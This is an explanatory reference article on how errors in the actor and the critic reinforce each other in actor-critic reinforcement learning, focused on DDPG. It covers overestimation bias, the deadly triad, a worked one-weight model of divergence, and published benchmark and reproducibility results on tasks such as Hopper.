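# How an actor and its critic amplify each other's errors in reinforcement learning

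## What do the actor and the critic learn from each other?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Actor-critic methods split this job between two functions, now usually neural networks. The actor takes in the agent's situation and outputs an action. The critic takes in the situation and an action, and estimates the reward that will follow if the actor chooses every later action. The actor trains on these estimates, and its choices in turn affect what the critic is trained to predict, so an error in one network can reinforce an error in the other.

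The approach suits problems in which an action is a set of continuous numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints. Much of the research on the pair's errors concerns one such algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), and its descendants. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced DDPG in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) and trained it on more than 20 simulated physics tasks, using the same learning settings for every task.

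### States, rewards and values

The example here is Hopper, a common test task in which a simulated two-dimensional robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot must hop forward. The details below come from the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, an open-source library. The state s is a list of 11 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities. The action a consists of three torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. After every action the simulator advances by 0.008 seconds and returns a reward r, which is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds).

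A violent push may earn a high reward now and a fall half a second later, so the agent has to count future rewards too. The return is their discounted sum:

R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Lillicrap and colleagues used 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. With the same discount factor, a robot that stood still for ever and collected 1 point per step would have a return of 100.

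A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In DDPG the policy is deterministic, so the actor maps each state to one action, π(s). The action-value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Because a can be any action, even one that π would never choose, Q^π can be used to compare the actor's current choice with its alternatives. The critic is a network Q(s, a) that approximates Q^π.

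True action-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which s′ stands for the next state and E for an average over any randomness in the environment:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′, π(s′)) ]

An action's value is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. For the robot that stands still, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, this gives 100 = 1 + 0.99 × 100.

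Nobody knows the true values in advance, so training puts the critic's current estimate for the next state, s′, on the right-hand side of the equation and moves its estimate for the current state, s, towards the result. This method, called bootstrapping, lets the critic learn from a single step of experience instead of waiting until the episode ends and adding up the actual rewards. But any error in the estimate for s′ passes into the estimate for s.

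### Why the actor stands in for a maximum

An older method, Q-learning, has no separate actor. It chooses the action with the highest estimated value, and its training target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), likewise takes the maximum over all possible next actions a′. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, learned to play Atari video games this way. Atari games have only a few joystick moves, so a program can estimate the value of each one and compare them.

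Torques are continuous, so the possible actions can't all be listed. A designer could divide each joint's range into a few settings, but the number of combinations multiplies with every joint. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of a seven-jointed arm, which has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions with only three settings per joint. Hopper would have 27 actions at that resolution, and 9,261 if each torque could vary in steps of 0.1. A numerical optimiser could search the continuous range instead, but it would have to run at every time step, both to choose actions and to compute targets.

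DDPG trains the actor to output an action that the critic rates highly, then uses that action wherever Q-learning would take the maximum. OpenAI's tutorial *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* writes this as max Q(s, a) ≈ Q(s, π(s)). The accuracy of this approximation depends on the actor, which may not find the highest-rated action because training only moves it from its current output toward actions the critic rates higher.

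### One training step of DDPG

DDPG maintains an actor π, a critic Q, and a slowly updated copy of each. These copies, the target networks π′ and Q′, start out identical to the originals. The algorithm also keeps a replay buffer, a store of past experience that held up to a million entries in the original experiments. At each time step, it does the following:

1. It acts with noise. The actor computes π(s), the algorithm adds a random disturbance, and the robot applies the resulting torques. Without the disturbance a deterministic actor would always do the same thing in the same state, and the data would hold little about the alternatives. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that persists over several steps, because bodies have momentum; according to OpenAI, plain Gaussian noise works just as well.

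2. It stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer. When the buffer is full, the oldest entries go.

3. It draws a batch of transitions at random, 64 in the original experiments. Successive moments of one hop look much alike, and most optimisation methods assume independent samples. Random draws from a large buffer come closer to that.

4. It computes a target for each transition in the batch: y = r + γ Q′(s′, π′(s′)). If the robot has fallen at s′, no further reward can follow and y is simply r.

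5. It fits the critic, by a gradient step that reduces the average of (y − Q(s, a))² over the batch.

6. It moves the actor along the critic's gradient. With φ for the actor's weights, the direction is the batch average of ∇ₐQ(s, a) × ∇ᵩπ(s), where the first factor takes its value at a = π(s).

7. It updates the target networks. Every weight θ′ in a copy moves a small fraction τ of the way towards the corresponding weight θ in the original: θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′, with τ = 0.001.

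To illustrate steps 4 and 5 with invented numbers, suppose a stored transition has reward 2 and the target critic's estimate for the target actor's next action is 150. Then y = 2 + 0.99 × 150 = 150.5. If the critic's current estimate for the stored state and action is 140, step 5 raises it a little. Only 2 of the 150.5 came from the simulator, and the rest is an estimate.

The product of two gradients in step 6 comes from the chain rule. The first factor describes how the critic's estimate would change with each torque, and the second describes how each torque depends on the actor's weights. If the first factor for some state is (0.5, −0.2, 0), the critic's estimate would rise with more torque at the thigh and less at the next joint, so the actor's weights shift to move its output in that direction. The critic's weights stay fixed during this step.

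The two networks depend on each other at steps 4 and 6. In step 4, the critic's target uses the action the actor would choose in the next state, so the critic learns the value of taking an action and then following the actor. In step 6, the actor's direction of change comes entirely from the critic. This step doesn't use the reward, and it takes the critic's gradient at the actor's current output, π(s), rather than at the action the robot took.

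The target networks address a difficulty in step 5. Two successive states of the robot are so similar that an update which raises the critic's estimate at s will usually raise it at s′ as well. If y came from the same network, the target would then rise too and stay ahead of the estimate. The copies slow this down. With τ = 0.001, a copy needs about 690 updates to close half the gap to an original that doesn't change, which at one update per step is less than a full-length Hopper episode. Lillicrap and colleagues needed copies of both networks to train the critic consistently without divergence (growth of its estimates without bound), and learning without target networks went very poorly in many of their environments. They accepted that the delay might slow learning. Even with the delay, the critic's current estimates still affect its own later targets.

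### Off-policy and offline data

Most of the transitions in the replay buffer come from earlier versions of the actor, with noise added to their actions. Training on actions chosen by another policy is called off-policy training, whereas on-policy methods use only fresh data from the current policy. The algorithm can use old data because the Bellman equation holds for any action in any state, however the action was chosen. A record that certain torques in a certain posture led to a certain next posture stays true after the actor has changed. The current policy matters only at s′, where the algorithm needs the value of π′(s′).

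But the buffer may contain nothing like π′(s′). If the robot has never tried similar torques in a similar posture, the critic must extrapolate their value from other actions. Distribution shift is the difference between the state-action pairs in the data and those the current actor would produce. In ordinary online training, the robot soon carries out the actor's new choices, with some added noise, and their outcomes enter the buffer. In offline training, the dataset is fixed and the algorithm collects no new experience, so a mistaken extrapolation isn't tested in this way.

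Two sets of benchmarks recur in this research. The Farama Foundation lists eleven MuJoCo control tasks, named after the physics engine that simulates them. The simulated bodies range from a pole on a cart to Hopper and its two-legged relative Walker2d, and they must balance, reach, run or swim. For offline training, *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides fixed datasets, typically of a million steps each, and a simulator for testing the resulting policy.

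The D4RL datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d differ in which policies produced the data. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" contains everything collected in the replay buffer until training reached that medium level, and "medium-expert" is half expert demonstrations and half weaker data. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) still describes D4RL as the default offline benchmark, although the original datasets depend on software that nobody maintains any more. It rebuilds the navigation and manipulation datasets on current software, but its locomotion data are new and come from stronger experts, so scores on them are not directly comparable with those in older papers.

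### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Overestimation is the amount by which the critic's estimate exceeds the true value of the same action under the same policy. It can arise even when the errors in the estimates average zero. Suppose three actions are each truly worth 10, and the estimate for each is off by a random amount, uniformly spread between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 10.5, because taking the maximum selects the largest error. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general case. For n equally good actions with independent errors uniformly spread between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which makes a Q-learning target too high by γ times that amount. With 27 actions instead of three, the excess in the example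 grows from 0.5 to about 0.93. The excess disappears when one action is so much better than the others that its range of possible estimates does not overlap with theirs.

Thrun and Schwartz also trained a simulated robot to find its way to a goal worth 1 point. With one of the function approximators they tried, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more.

An actor moves towards actions with high estimates rather than comparing items on a list, and those estimates can be high partly because of error. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves a version of the overestimation bias for actor-critic methods. After a small enough actor step along the critic's gradient, the critic's average estimate for the new policy is at least as high as the true value. The proof assumes that the critic does not underestimate, on average,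 the value of the policy that a step along the true gradient would have produced.

### The deadly triad

The deadly triad is the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy training and function approximation. An algorithm with all three, such as DDPG, can diverge. Function approximation means using a network or other formula with shared weights instead of a table with a separate entry for every state.

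van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate the mechanism with a tiny example from earlier theoretical work. There are two states, the first leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The approximator has a single weight w and estimates the first state at w and the second at 2w. Suppose training updates only the first state. Its target is γ × 2w, which for γ = 0.99 is 1.98w, nearly double the present estimate. Moving w towards that target also raises the estimate for the second state, and so the next target is higher still. With a step size of 0.1 the weight grows by 9.8 per cent at each update and is more than 11,000 times its starting value after a hundred. Training on the second state as often as the policy really visits it would pull w back to zero. No actor takes part in any of this and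 the policy never changes, so a critic whose estimates run away is not in itself evidence that an actor drove them up.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a target network slows the growth in this example but doesn't stop it. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved convergence for several linear algorithms that otherwise diverge, but their proofs rely on a modified rule for updating the target network and on ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Neither result covers deep networks.

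In experiments with deep networks, the problem is milder than the toy example would suggest. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran DQN variants on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings per game. Their rewards and discount factor meant that no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, estimates exceeded that limit at some point in 61 per cent of runs. They frequently passed a million, but they typically came back down and did not grow without bound in any run. Runs that bootstrapped on a separate target network were the most stable. All of these variants take the maximum over a short list of joystick moves. DDPG replaces that maximum with a second network, the actor, and every update moves the actor towards actions the critic rates more highly.

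## How does one wrong estimate grow?

The error loop is the cycle in which the actor moves to overrated actions and the critic bootstraps on them. A small mistake in the critic is enough to start it, and each step is an ordinary DDPG update. Whether the mistake then grows or fades depends on its sign and on whether the actor reaches the badly overrated actions before the critic's training removes the error that leads towards them.

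### Once round the loop

In this example with invented numbers, Hopper is in mid-hop, in a posture s′. The actor sets the thigh torque to 0.3, and the critic correctly estimates that action's value at 150. A torque of 0.8 would make the robot stumble and is worth only 140. The replay buffer contains no similar examples, so the critic extrapolates and estimates 160.

This extrapolation is the critic's error, but what follows would be the same if the error had another origin. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves for Q-learning that estimation errors from any source can drive the estimates up, even when the estimates are correct on average. An earlier calculation by Thrun and Schwartz assumed that the errors of different actions are independent, but the newer proof doesn't need that assumption.

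Next, the actor adjusts its torque using only the slope of the critic's estimate at the current torque, without comparing 150 with 160. If the estimate climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.8, each update raises the torque slightly. An error affects these updates only if it differs from one action to the next. Raising the estimate of every torque by the same 10 points would leave the slope unchanged, so it would not move the actor.

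Then the critic computes its targets at the shifted action. Suppose the actor has moved to 0.8, the target actor has caught up with it, and the buffer holds a transition that ends in s′ with a reward of 2. The target for that transition has risen from 2 + 0.99 × 150 = 150.5 to 2 + 0.99 × 160 = 160.4, although the true value has dropped to 2 + 0.99 × 140 = 140.6. The stored transition is accurate, so the error comes entirely from the critic's own estimate for a torque that the robot has never tried in that posture.

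From there the error spreads to earlier states. An overestimate of 20 at s′ becomes 19.8 one step earlier and about 7 a hundred steps earlier. Small errors along the way add up as well. Fujimoto and colleagues write δ for the residual that training leaves at each state and action, so that Q(s, a) = r + γ E[Q(s′, a′)] − δ(s, a). Replacing Q(s′, a′) by the same expression, and repeating this for every later state, gives

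Q(s₀, a₀) = E[ (r₀ − δ₀) + γ (r₁ − δ₁) + γ² (r₂ − δ₂) + … ]

The critic therefore estimates the return minus the discounted sum of all later residuals. If the residual δ is −0.1 at every step, which is small compared with a value of 150, the estimate is 10 too high at a discount factor of 0.99.

The error can grow when the raised estimates push the actor further. Training that raises the critic's estimate at one state also changes its estimates at neighbouring states and for torques outside the data. If it raises the estimates for the overrated torques more than the rest, the slope steepens, the actor moves on to, say, 0.9, and the next targets are higher again. But if it raises the estimates for all torques equally, the slope doesn't change and the actor gets no extra push.

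*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the same cycle in offline training an "Out-of-distribution Amplification Loop". Out-of-distribution actions are those that the data don't cover. In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) use "co-adaptation" for the growing similarity between the critic's internal features at successive state-action pairs, not for the actor and critic's influence on each other.

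### Why underestimates tend to die out

Suppose instead that the critic underestimates the value of torque 0.8, putting it at 120. The slope at 0.3 now points away from 0.8, so the actor doesn't go there. No target then includes the estimate of 120, and the error remains without affecting other estimates. If the critic underestimates the actor's current torque but estimates the neighbouring ones correctly, the actor moves to a neighbour and the targets recover. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer a critic that errs on the low side because the policy update explicitly propagates the values of overestimated actions but not those of underestimated ones.

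The protection fails when the critic underrates every action in a state by the same amount. The actor then has no higher-rated action to switch to, and the error passes back to earlier states like any other error.

Q-learning uses an exact maximum in place of the actor. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) proves that if the initial errors average zero, the average error is zero or positive at every later update. Taking the maximum can only add to what a plain average would give, and the excess may grow each time it goes through another maximum.

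Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, splits the error of each estimate into its positive and negative parts and bounds how long each can last. The highest estimate in a state cannot be lower than the estimate for the truly best action, so underestimates of inferior actions do no harm, and a single fixed system in which the agent always takes the best action bounds the negative part. However, an inferior action can have the highest estimate if it is overestimated enough, so the bound on the positive part has to allow for every possible policy. This bound can shrink more slowly than the bound on the negative part, but never faster.

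Lee's example has one state, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Both actions lead back to the same state with no reward, so their true values are zero. One action starts with an estimate of −20 and gets nine tenths of the updates, while the other starts at +1 and gets the rest. In the noise-free version, with a step size of 0.05, Lee's formulas imply that the error of −20 is gone after 69 updates. By then the error of +1 has fallen only to 0.97, and it takes almost 1,400 updates to halve. Both targets use the higher estimate, so the overestimate slows its own correction and raises the other action's estimate towards it.

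Some of that gap comes from uneven sampling, since the overrated action is also rarely sampled in training. Lee states that the general result compares upper bounds and does not prove that every run of Q-learning overestimates. The overestimate also does not grow in this example. Each action has its own entry in a table, where an overestimate can linger but eventually decays if the discount factor is below 1. Overestimates can grow without bound only when the estimates share weights.

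### What the 2018 proof establishes

DDPG has no exact maximum, only an actor that takes small steps uphill, so the Q-learning results don't carry over automatically. Fujimoto and colleagues closed part of that gap by comparing two updates from the same starting policy π, with weights φ. One follows the critic's gradient, as DDPG does. The other is hypothetical and follows the gradient of the true values Q^π:

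φ_approx = φ + α × unit vector along E[ ∇ₐQ(s, a) ∇ᵩπ(s) ]

φ_true = φ + α × unit vector along E[ ∇ₐQ^π(s, a) ∇ᵩπ(s) ]

Both gradients with respect to the action take their values at a = π(s), and both steps have the same length α. The resulting policies are π_approx and π_true. Three inequalities connect them:

- E[Q(s, π_approx(s))] ≥ E[Q(s, π_true(s))]. For a short enough step, no direction raises the critic's average estimate faster than the critic's own gradient.
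- E[Q(s, π_true(s))] ≥ E[Q^π(s, π_true(s))]. This is an assumption: on average, the critic does not underestimate the policy that the true gradient would have produced.
- E[Q^π(s, π_true(s))] ≥ E[Q^π(s, π_approx(s))]. For a short enough step, no direction raises the true average faster than the true gradient.

Reading from the top of the list to the bottom gives the conclusion:

E[Q(s, π_approx(s))] ≥ E[Q^π(s, π_approx(s))]

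This is the actor-critic version of overestimation bias. Here, true value means the value of taking the new action once and then following the old policy. As an invented example, suppose the critic correctly values π_true at 151. It values π_approx at 152 because the actor moved in the direction where the critic's estimate rose fastest. That was not the best direction, so the true value of π_approx is only 149, and the critic overestimates it by 3.

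The result depends heavily on the assumption about π_true. If the critic's estimate for π_true were 146 instead of 151, and its estimate for π_approx were 147, the first and last inequalities would still hold, but the estimate for π_approx would be 2 too low. The result also depends on the equal step lengths. DDPG does not rescale its gradients to a fixed length, and for that case the proof in the paper's appendix requires the stricter condition that the critic's average estimate equals the true average for every policy on some stretch of the way from π towards π_true.

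The proof covers a single step of the actor. The critic doesn't train or compute a target during that step, so the proof establishes the sign of the bias but not how the bias changes afterward. Fujimoto and colleagues argue informally that a bias which is minimal at each update may build up over many, and that an inaccurate critic may rate a bad action highly and so reinforce it at the next policy update. They call this a feedback loop. Their account is plausible, but they don't prove when the loop grows or fades.

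### A worked example with one state

The following model was constructed for this reference and is small enough to settle that question exactly. There is one state, which always returns to itself. Every reward is 0, so every action is truly worth 0. An action is a single number a between −1 and 1. The data are fixed, and every stored action is a = 0. The critic has one weight w:

Q(a) = w(1 + a)

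The critic's estimate is w for the stored action and 2w for a = 1. The discount factor is 0.9. There are no target networks, and training runs continuously instead of in separate steps.

When the actor's output is a, the critic's target is 0 + 0.9 × w(1 + a), and its estimate for the stored action is w. The difference between them is (0.9a − 0.1)w. The slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action is w. With learning rates η for the critic and κ for the actor, this gives

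dw/dt = η(0.9a − 0.1)w

da/dt = κw

The actor starts at a = 0, which matches the data. If it stayed there, the target would always be 0.9w, a little below the estimate, and any error would decay to zero. But a positive w pushes a up. Once a passes 1/9, the target 0.9(1 + a)w is larger than w, and the estimate starts to grow.

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves w as a function of a. From a starting weight w₀,

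w = w₀ + (η/κ)(0.45a² − 0.1a)

until a reaches one of its bounds. The lowest point of this curve is at a = 1/9, where w = w₀ − (η/κ)/180. If w is still positive there, the actor gets past 1/9 and the error grows. If w reaches zero before that, the slope vanishes, the actor stops, and the error is gone. The estimate therefore grows when

κw₀/η > 1/180

and otherwise dies out. A larger initial error helps it over the threshold, and so does a faster actor. Three cases show the possible outcomes:

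| Starting weight w₀ | Actor's learning rate | Where the action goes | What happens to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Equal to the critic's | Up to the bound at 1 | Dips to 0.094, stands at 0.45 when a reaches 1, then grows exponentially |
| 0.1 | 100 times lower | Stops near 0.0105 | Decays to 0 |
| −0.1 | Equal to the critic's | Stops near −0.373 | Rises to 0 |

In the diverging case, the action passes 1/9 after 1.2 units of time and reaches its bound after 6.5, where one unit is 1/η, the time the critic would take to close about 63 per cent of the gap to a fixed target. From then on, w doubles every 0.87 units. Ten units later it is above 1,300, while the true value of every action is still 0. Because w shrank for the first 1.2 units, someone who watched only the estimate for the stored action during that time would have thought the critic was correcting itself.

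The slower actor starts from the same error, but the critic corrects it before the actor can amplify it enough to diverge. With w₀ = 0.1, the actor must be more than 18 times slower than the critic to avoid divergence. The critic overestimates the chosen action throughout both runs, but only the run with the faster actor diverges, so the sign of the bias doesn't predict divergence.

With a negative starting weight, Q(a) is highest at the lowest a, so the actor lowers a. This shrinks the target relative to the estimate. When a is near −0.37, the error decays more than four times as fast as it would at a = 0. A negative error cannot grow in this model if the actor starts at a = 0, regardless of the error's size or the two learning rates.

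The threshold depends strongly on the discount factor γ. The estimate grows without bound when κw₀/η > (1 − γ)²/(2γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, the value that Lillicrap and colleagues used, lowers the threshold from 1/180 to 1/19,800. An actor that was 100 times too slow to make the estimate diverge at 0.9 would therefore make it diverge at 0.99.

Even with the policy frozen at a = 1, the critic would diverge on these data. The target would be 1.8w from the start, so w would grow at the rate 0.8η. This is again the two-state example of the deadly triad, with estimates w and 2w. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that it diverges for any discount factor above 1/2 when training updates only the first estimate. In the constructed model, then, the critic makes the error grow, and the actor moves the policy from a = 0, where the error would have died out, to a value where it can't.

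With the policy frozen, w also diverges in the same way whether it starts positive or negative. If a is held at 1 and w starts at −0.1, w falls to minus infinity. If the actor is allowed to learn from the same starting point, with equal learning rates for actor and critic, w falls to −0.456 and then returns to 0, while the action ends near −0.895. Here the actor's updates prevent the divergence, so the asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates comes entirely from the actor.

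The model leaves out several things that could break the loop. The data never include a record of the actor's new action, which online training would add. The critic also has only one weight, so it can't correct one estimate without changing all the others. In an example from van Hasselt and colleagues, the version with one weight diverged at a large enough discount factor even when training visited both states equally often. With a second trainable weight, the estimates rose at first, then fell and settled at the correct values.

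### From one weight to a network

Neural networks sometimes fail to escape in the same way, even though they have thousands of weights. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses the neural tangent kernel to explain why. The kernel measures how strongly a small training step at one input changes the network's output at another. Its value for two inputs is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights at those inputs.

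A critic update can also raise the estimate inside its own target. If the target, after discounting, rises more than the stored action's estimate, the gap between them widens with every update. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation. In the constructed model, the kernel is 1 between the stored action and itself, and 1 + a between the stored action and the policy's action. Self-excitation therefore begins when 0.9(1 + a) exceeds 1, which happens when a exceeds 1/9, the same threshold as before.

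With many transitions, the comparison becomes a matrix, and the sign of its largest eigenvalue replaces the simple inequality. Yue and colleagues varied the discount factor on D4RL tasks and found that a positive eigenvalue correctly identified the runs in which the estimates later exceeded a million.

Yue and colleagues found that in the plain networks in common use, a training step can change the output more for distant inputs than for similar ones. In a two-layer network with two inputs, a change in the output at the point (0.1, 0.2) came with a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4). They attribute this to such networks becoming almost linear far from the origin, so that a small change in slope near the data produces a large change in output at the edge of the range. Extreme actions then receive high estimates, and the policy shifts toward them. When estimates diverged in their offline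 runs, the policy's actions moved to the border of the permitted range, as the action does in the constructed model.

The error can grow faster or slower than exponentially. In the constructed model the kernel depends only on the action, but in a deep network it grows with the weights, so each round of growth speeds up the next. For a two-layer network under plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that 1 divided by the size of the error falls in a straight line to zero at a definite step, where the estimate becomes infinite. Yue and colleagues fitted such a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run. Extended forward, the line reached zero at step 605, and the run broke down there. Growth is slower under Adam, an optimiser that is more common in practice and rescales the update to each weight. With Adam, the estimates of a three-layer network grew roughly as the cube of the number of steps.

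These predictions apply to the late phase of a failure. The theory assumes that the policy's preferred actions have stopped moving and that the kernel has settled into a fixed pattern, though its overall size can still change. Yue and colleagues observed both in their experiments. They attribute the stable actions to the high estimates that extreme actions receive, but they do not know why training reaches this steady state. Their analysis replaces the separate actor with an exact maximum and omits the slow averaging of target networks. They do not extend it to online training, where new transitions disturb the kernel. The analysis describes the runaway after a has reached 1 much better than it describes how the actor gets there.

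### Divergence that needs a moving policy

In the constructed model, freezing the actor in the wrong place is as bad as letting it learn, but this isn't true in every case. *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (Fairbank and Alonso, 2012) presents a problem in which a changing policy makes several algorithms diverge, including some that are proven to converge when the policy is fixed.

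Fairbank and Alonso's agent starts at zero on a line and moves twice. It is penalized for the square of each move and the square of its final distance from zero, so the best plan is to stay put. Its policy is greedy, so it always takes the action with the highest estimated value. The critic's weights determine the moves, the moves determine which positions and penalties the critic learns from, and these change the weights. For an algorithm that trains the slope of the critic's value estimates instead of the estimates themselves, they reduced this cycle to a pair of linear equations. With suitably chosen constants, the weights spiral outwards from the correct solution. Other algorithms they ran with the same settings also diverged.

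One of the algorithms was TD(1), which trains the critic on the complete observed return and so doesn't bootstrap. It converges when the policy is fixed, because it is then doing ordinary gradient descent on a fixed error, but it can diverge with the greedy policy, because every change in the critic changes the behaviour that produces the returns. Extrapolated targets and self-excitation through them can't explain this divergence, so the interaction between actor and critic can be unstable even without bootstrapping.

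Fairbank and Alonso chose their constants to produce divergence, so their example doesn't show how common divergence is. They extend the result to actor-critic methods in which the actor trains to completion between critic updates, provided the actor is flexible enough to match the greedy policy. In the constructed one-state model, this corresponds to an infinitely fast actor, and any positive error, however small, is above the threshold. DDPG instead gives the actor one gradient step for each critic update, so how fast its actor changes relative to its critic depends on learning rates, target networks and the shape of the critic.

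## What has been recorded when DDPG training goes wrong?

An experimenter can check whether a critic overestimates by comparing its estimates for the actor's choices in a set of saved states with the discounted rewards the actor goes on to collect from those states. Lillicrap and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they introduced DDPG, plotting the critic's estimates after training against the returns in test episodes for five separately trained copies of the agent. In simple tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum or a pole on a cart, the estimates were accurate and showed no systematic bias. In harder tasks they were less accurate, but the actors still learned good policies.

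An inaccurate critic can still train a good actor, because an error that is the same for every torque doesn't change the slope the actor follows. The plots show only finished agents, so they don't show whether the estimates exceeded the returns earlier in training.

### The gap during training

Fujimoto and colleagues tracked the gap between the critic's estimates and the true values while training DDPG for one million steps on Hopper and Walker2d. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states. To estimate the true value, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, starting from states in the replay buffer, and averaged the discounted returns. They found that the critic's estimates were clearly too high on both tasks, but they published the result only as curves and put no number on the gap.

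The gap between the critic's estimates and the true value was much smaller when the measurement was repeated with a modified critic, whose training target uses the lower of two critics' estimates. The true value was measured the same way in both cases, so the measurement method can't account for the whole gap in DDPG.

This is good evidence of overestimation, but overestimation is only one part of the error loop. A critic trained on slowly updated targets partly estimates the returns of an older actor, so if the actor has since got worse, the critic will overestimate for that reason alone. A critic can also overestimate because it extrapolates badly, even when the policy isn't changing. An average excess of 20 could mean 20 in every state, or 200 in a tenth of them and zero in the rest. The average also doesn't show whether the excess varies from torque to torque.

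### Best scores and final scores

Most results for DDPG are scores, meaning the undiscounted total reward of an episode, so they aren't on the same scale as the critic's discounted estimates. A Hopper that earns 2 points per step scores 2,000 over a full 1,000-step episode, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the correct estimate is about 200.

Fujimoto and colleagues compared three algorithms over ten runs each: DDPG as implemented in OpenAI's Baselines library, DDPG with their own retuned settings, and their successor to DDPG, Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient (TD3). TD3 uses the retuned settings and adds a second critic, less frequent actor updates and noise on the actions in the critic's targets. In each cell of the table, the first number is the best average return in a million steps, and the second is the average over the last ten evaluations.

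| Task | DDPG, standard | DDPG, retuned | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,306 / 3,163 | 8,577 / 8,401 | 9,637 / 9,533 |
| Walker2d | 1,844 / 1,521 | 3,098 / 2,362 | 4,683 / 4,565 |
| Hopper | 2,020 / 1,732 | 1,860 / 1,062 | 3,564 / 3,305 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 1,005 / 816 | 889 / 564 | 4,372 / 4,185 |

Judged by the best scores, retuning alone closed 83 per cent of the gap between standard DDPG and TD3 on HalfCheetah and 44 per cent on Walker2d, but made the score slightly worse on Hopper and Ant. A low DDPG score alone is therefore not evidence of the error loop. The score of 3,306 on HalfCheetah was mostly due to poor settings, since better ones brought the same algorithm to 8,577. The loop is a more plausible cause on Ant, where the score rose only when Fujimoto and colleagues added changes aimed at the critic's errors.

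The retuning raised the actor's learning rate tenfold, to the same value as the critic's. This may have caused the losses on Hopper and Ant, since a faster actor makes divergence more likely in the one-state model of the previous section. But the retuning also made the target networks follow five times faster, enlarged the batches, removed a penalty on large critic weights, and changed the exploration noise and the critic's input layer, so we can't tell from the scores which of these changes caused the losses.

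The drop from best to final score is more informative. Some drop is expected, because the best of 200 evaluations is partly luck. TD3 lost between 1 and 7 per cent. Retuned DDPG lost 2 per cent on HalfCheetah but 24 per cent on Walker2d, 37 per cent on Ant and 43 per cent on Hopper. Noisier curves would widen the drop without any lasting decline, but 43 per cent seems large for noise in an average of ten runs. It suggests that some Hopper runs learned to hop and then lost the ability. The averages don't show whether a few runs collapsed for good or many kept going up and down.

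### How much of a bad score is luck, settings or code?

DDPG's results varied between runs from the beginning. Lillicrap and colleagues scaled their scores so that random actions earn 0 and a planner with full knowledge of the simulator earns 1. On Walker2d, five runs averaged 0.705 and the best scored 1.573. In a car-racing game, some runs learned to complete a circuit while others did not learn a sensible policy.

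The contrast was sharper without target networks. On Hopper the average fell from 0.676 to 0.078, yet the best run still reached 0.917, close to the best run with target networks (0.936). Even the pendulum's average fell from 0.946 to 0.099, though its best run reached 0.951. So DDPG could still learn good policies without target networks, but it rarely did. Lillicrap and colleagues don't report the critics' estimates for the failed runs, so we can't tell how many of them diverged.

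Other groups then found it hard to reproduce DDPG's scores. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) lists DDPG among the effective methods for training neural-network policies. Its average scores for DDPG, as reprinted in later work, were 2,149 on HalfCheetah and 267 on Hopper. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an on-policy method that limits how far each update can change the policy, scored 1,183 on Hopper.

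In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) tuned DDPG and reached averages of 3,725 on HalfCheetah and 858 on Hopper after about 125,000 episodes. Changing the network size or batch size made little difference on Hopper. The highest average they recorded there, 1,642, came in the first tenth of training. They also ran their best settings ten times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and the noise), and randomly split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average curves differed, and the researchers concluded that they could not get stable results on either task, even with tuned settings.

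DDPG's results also depend on which implementation is used. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran DDPG from three public code libraries for two million steps, with five seeds each. With an actor of two 64-unit layers, the average return on HalfCheetah was 4,198 with OpenAI's Baselines, 2,771 with rllabplusplus and 1,573 with rllab, the library from the 2016 benchmark. The highest is 2.7 times the lowest, about the same ratio that Fujimoto and colleagues got from retuning.

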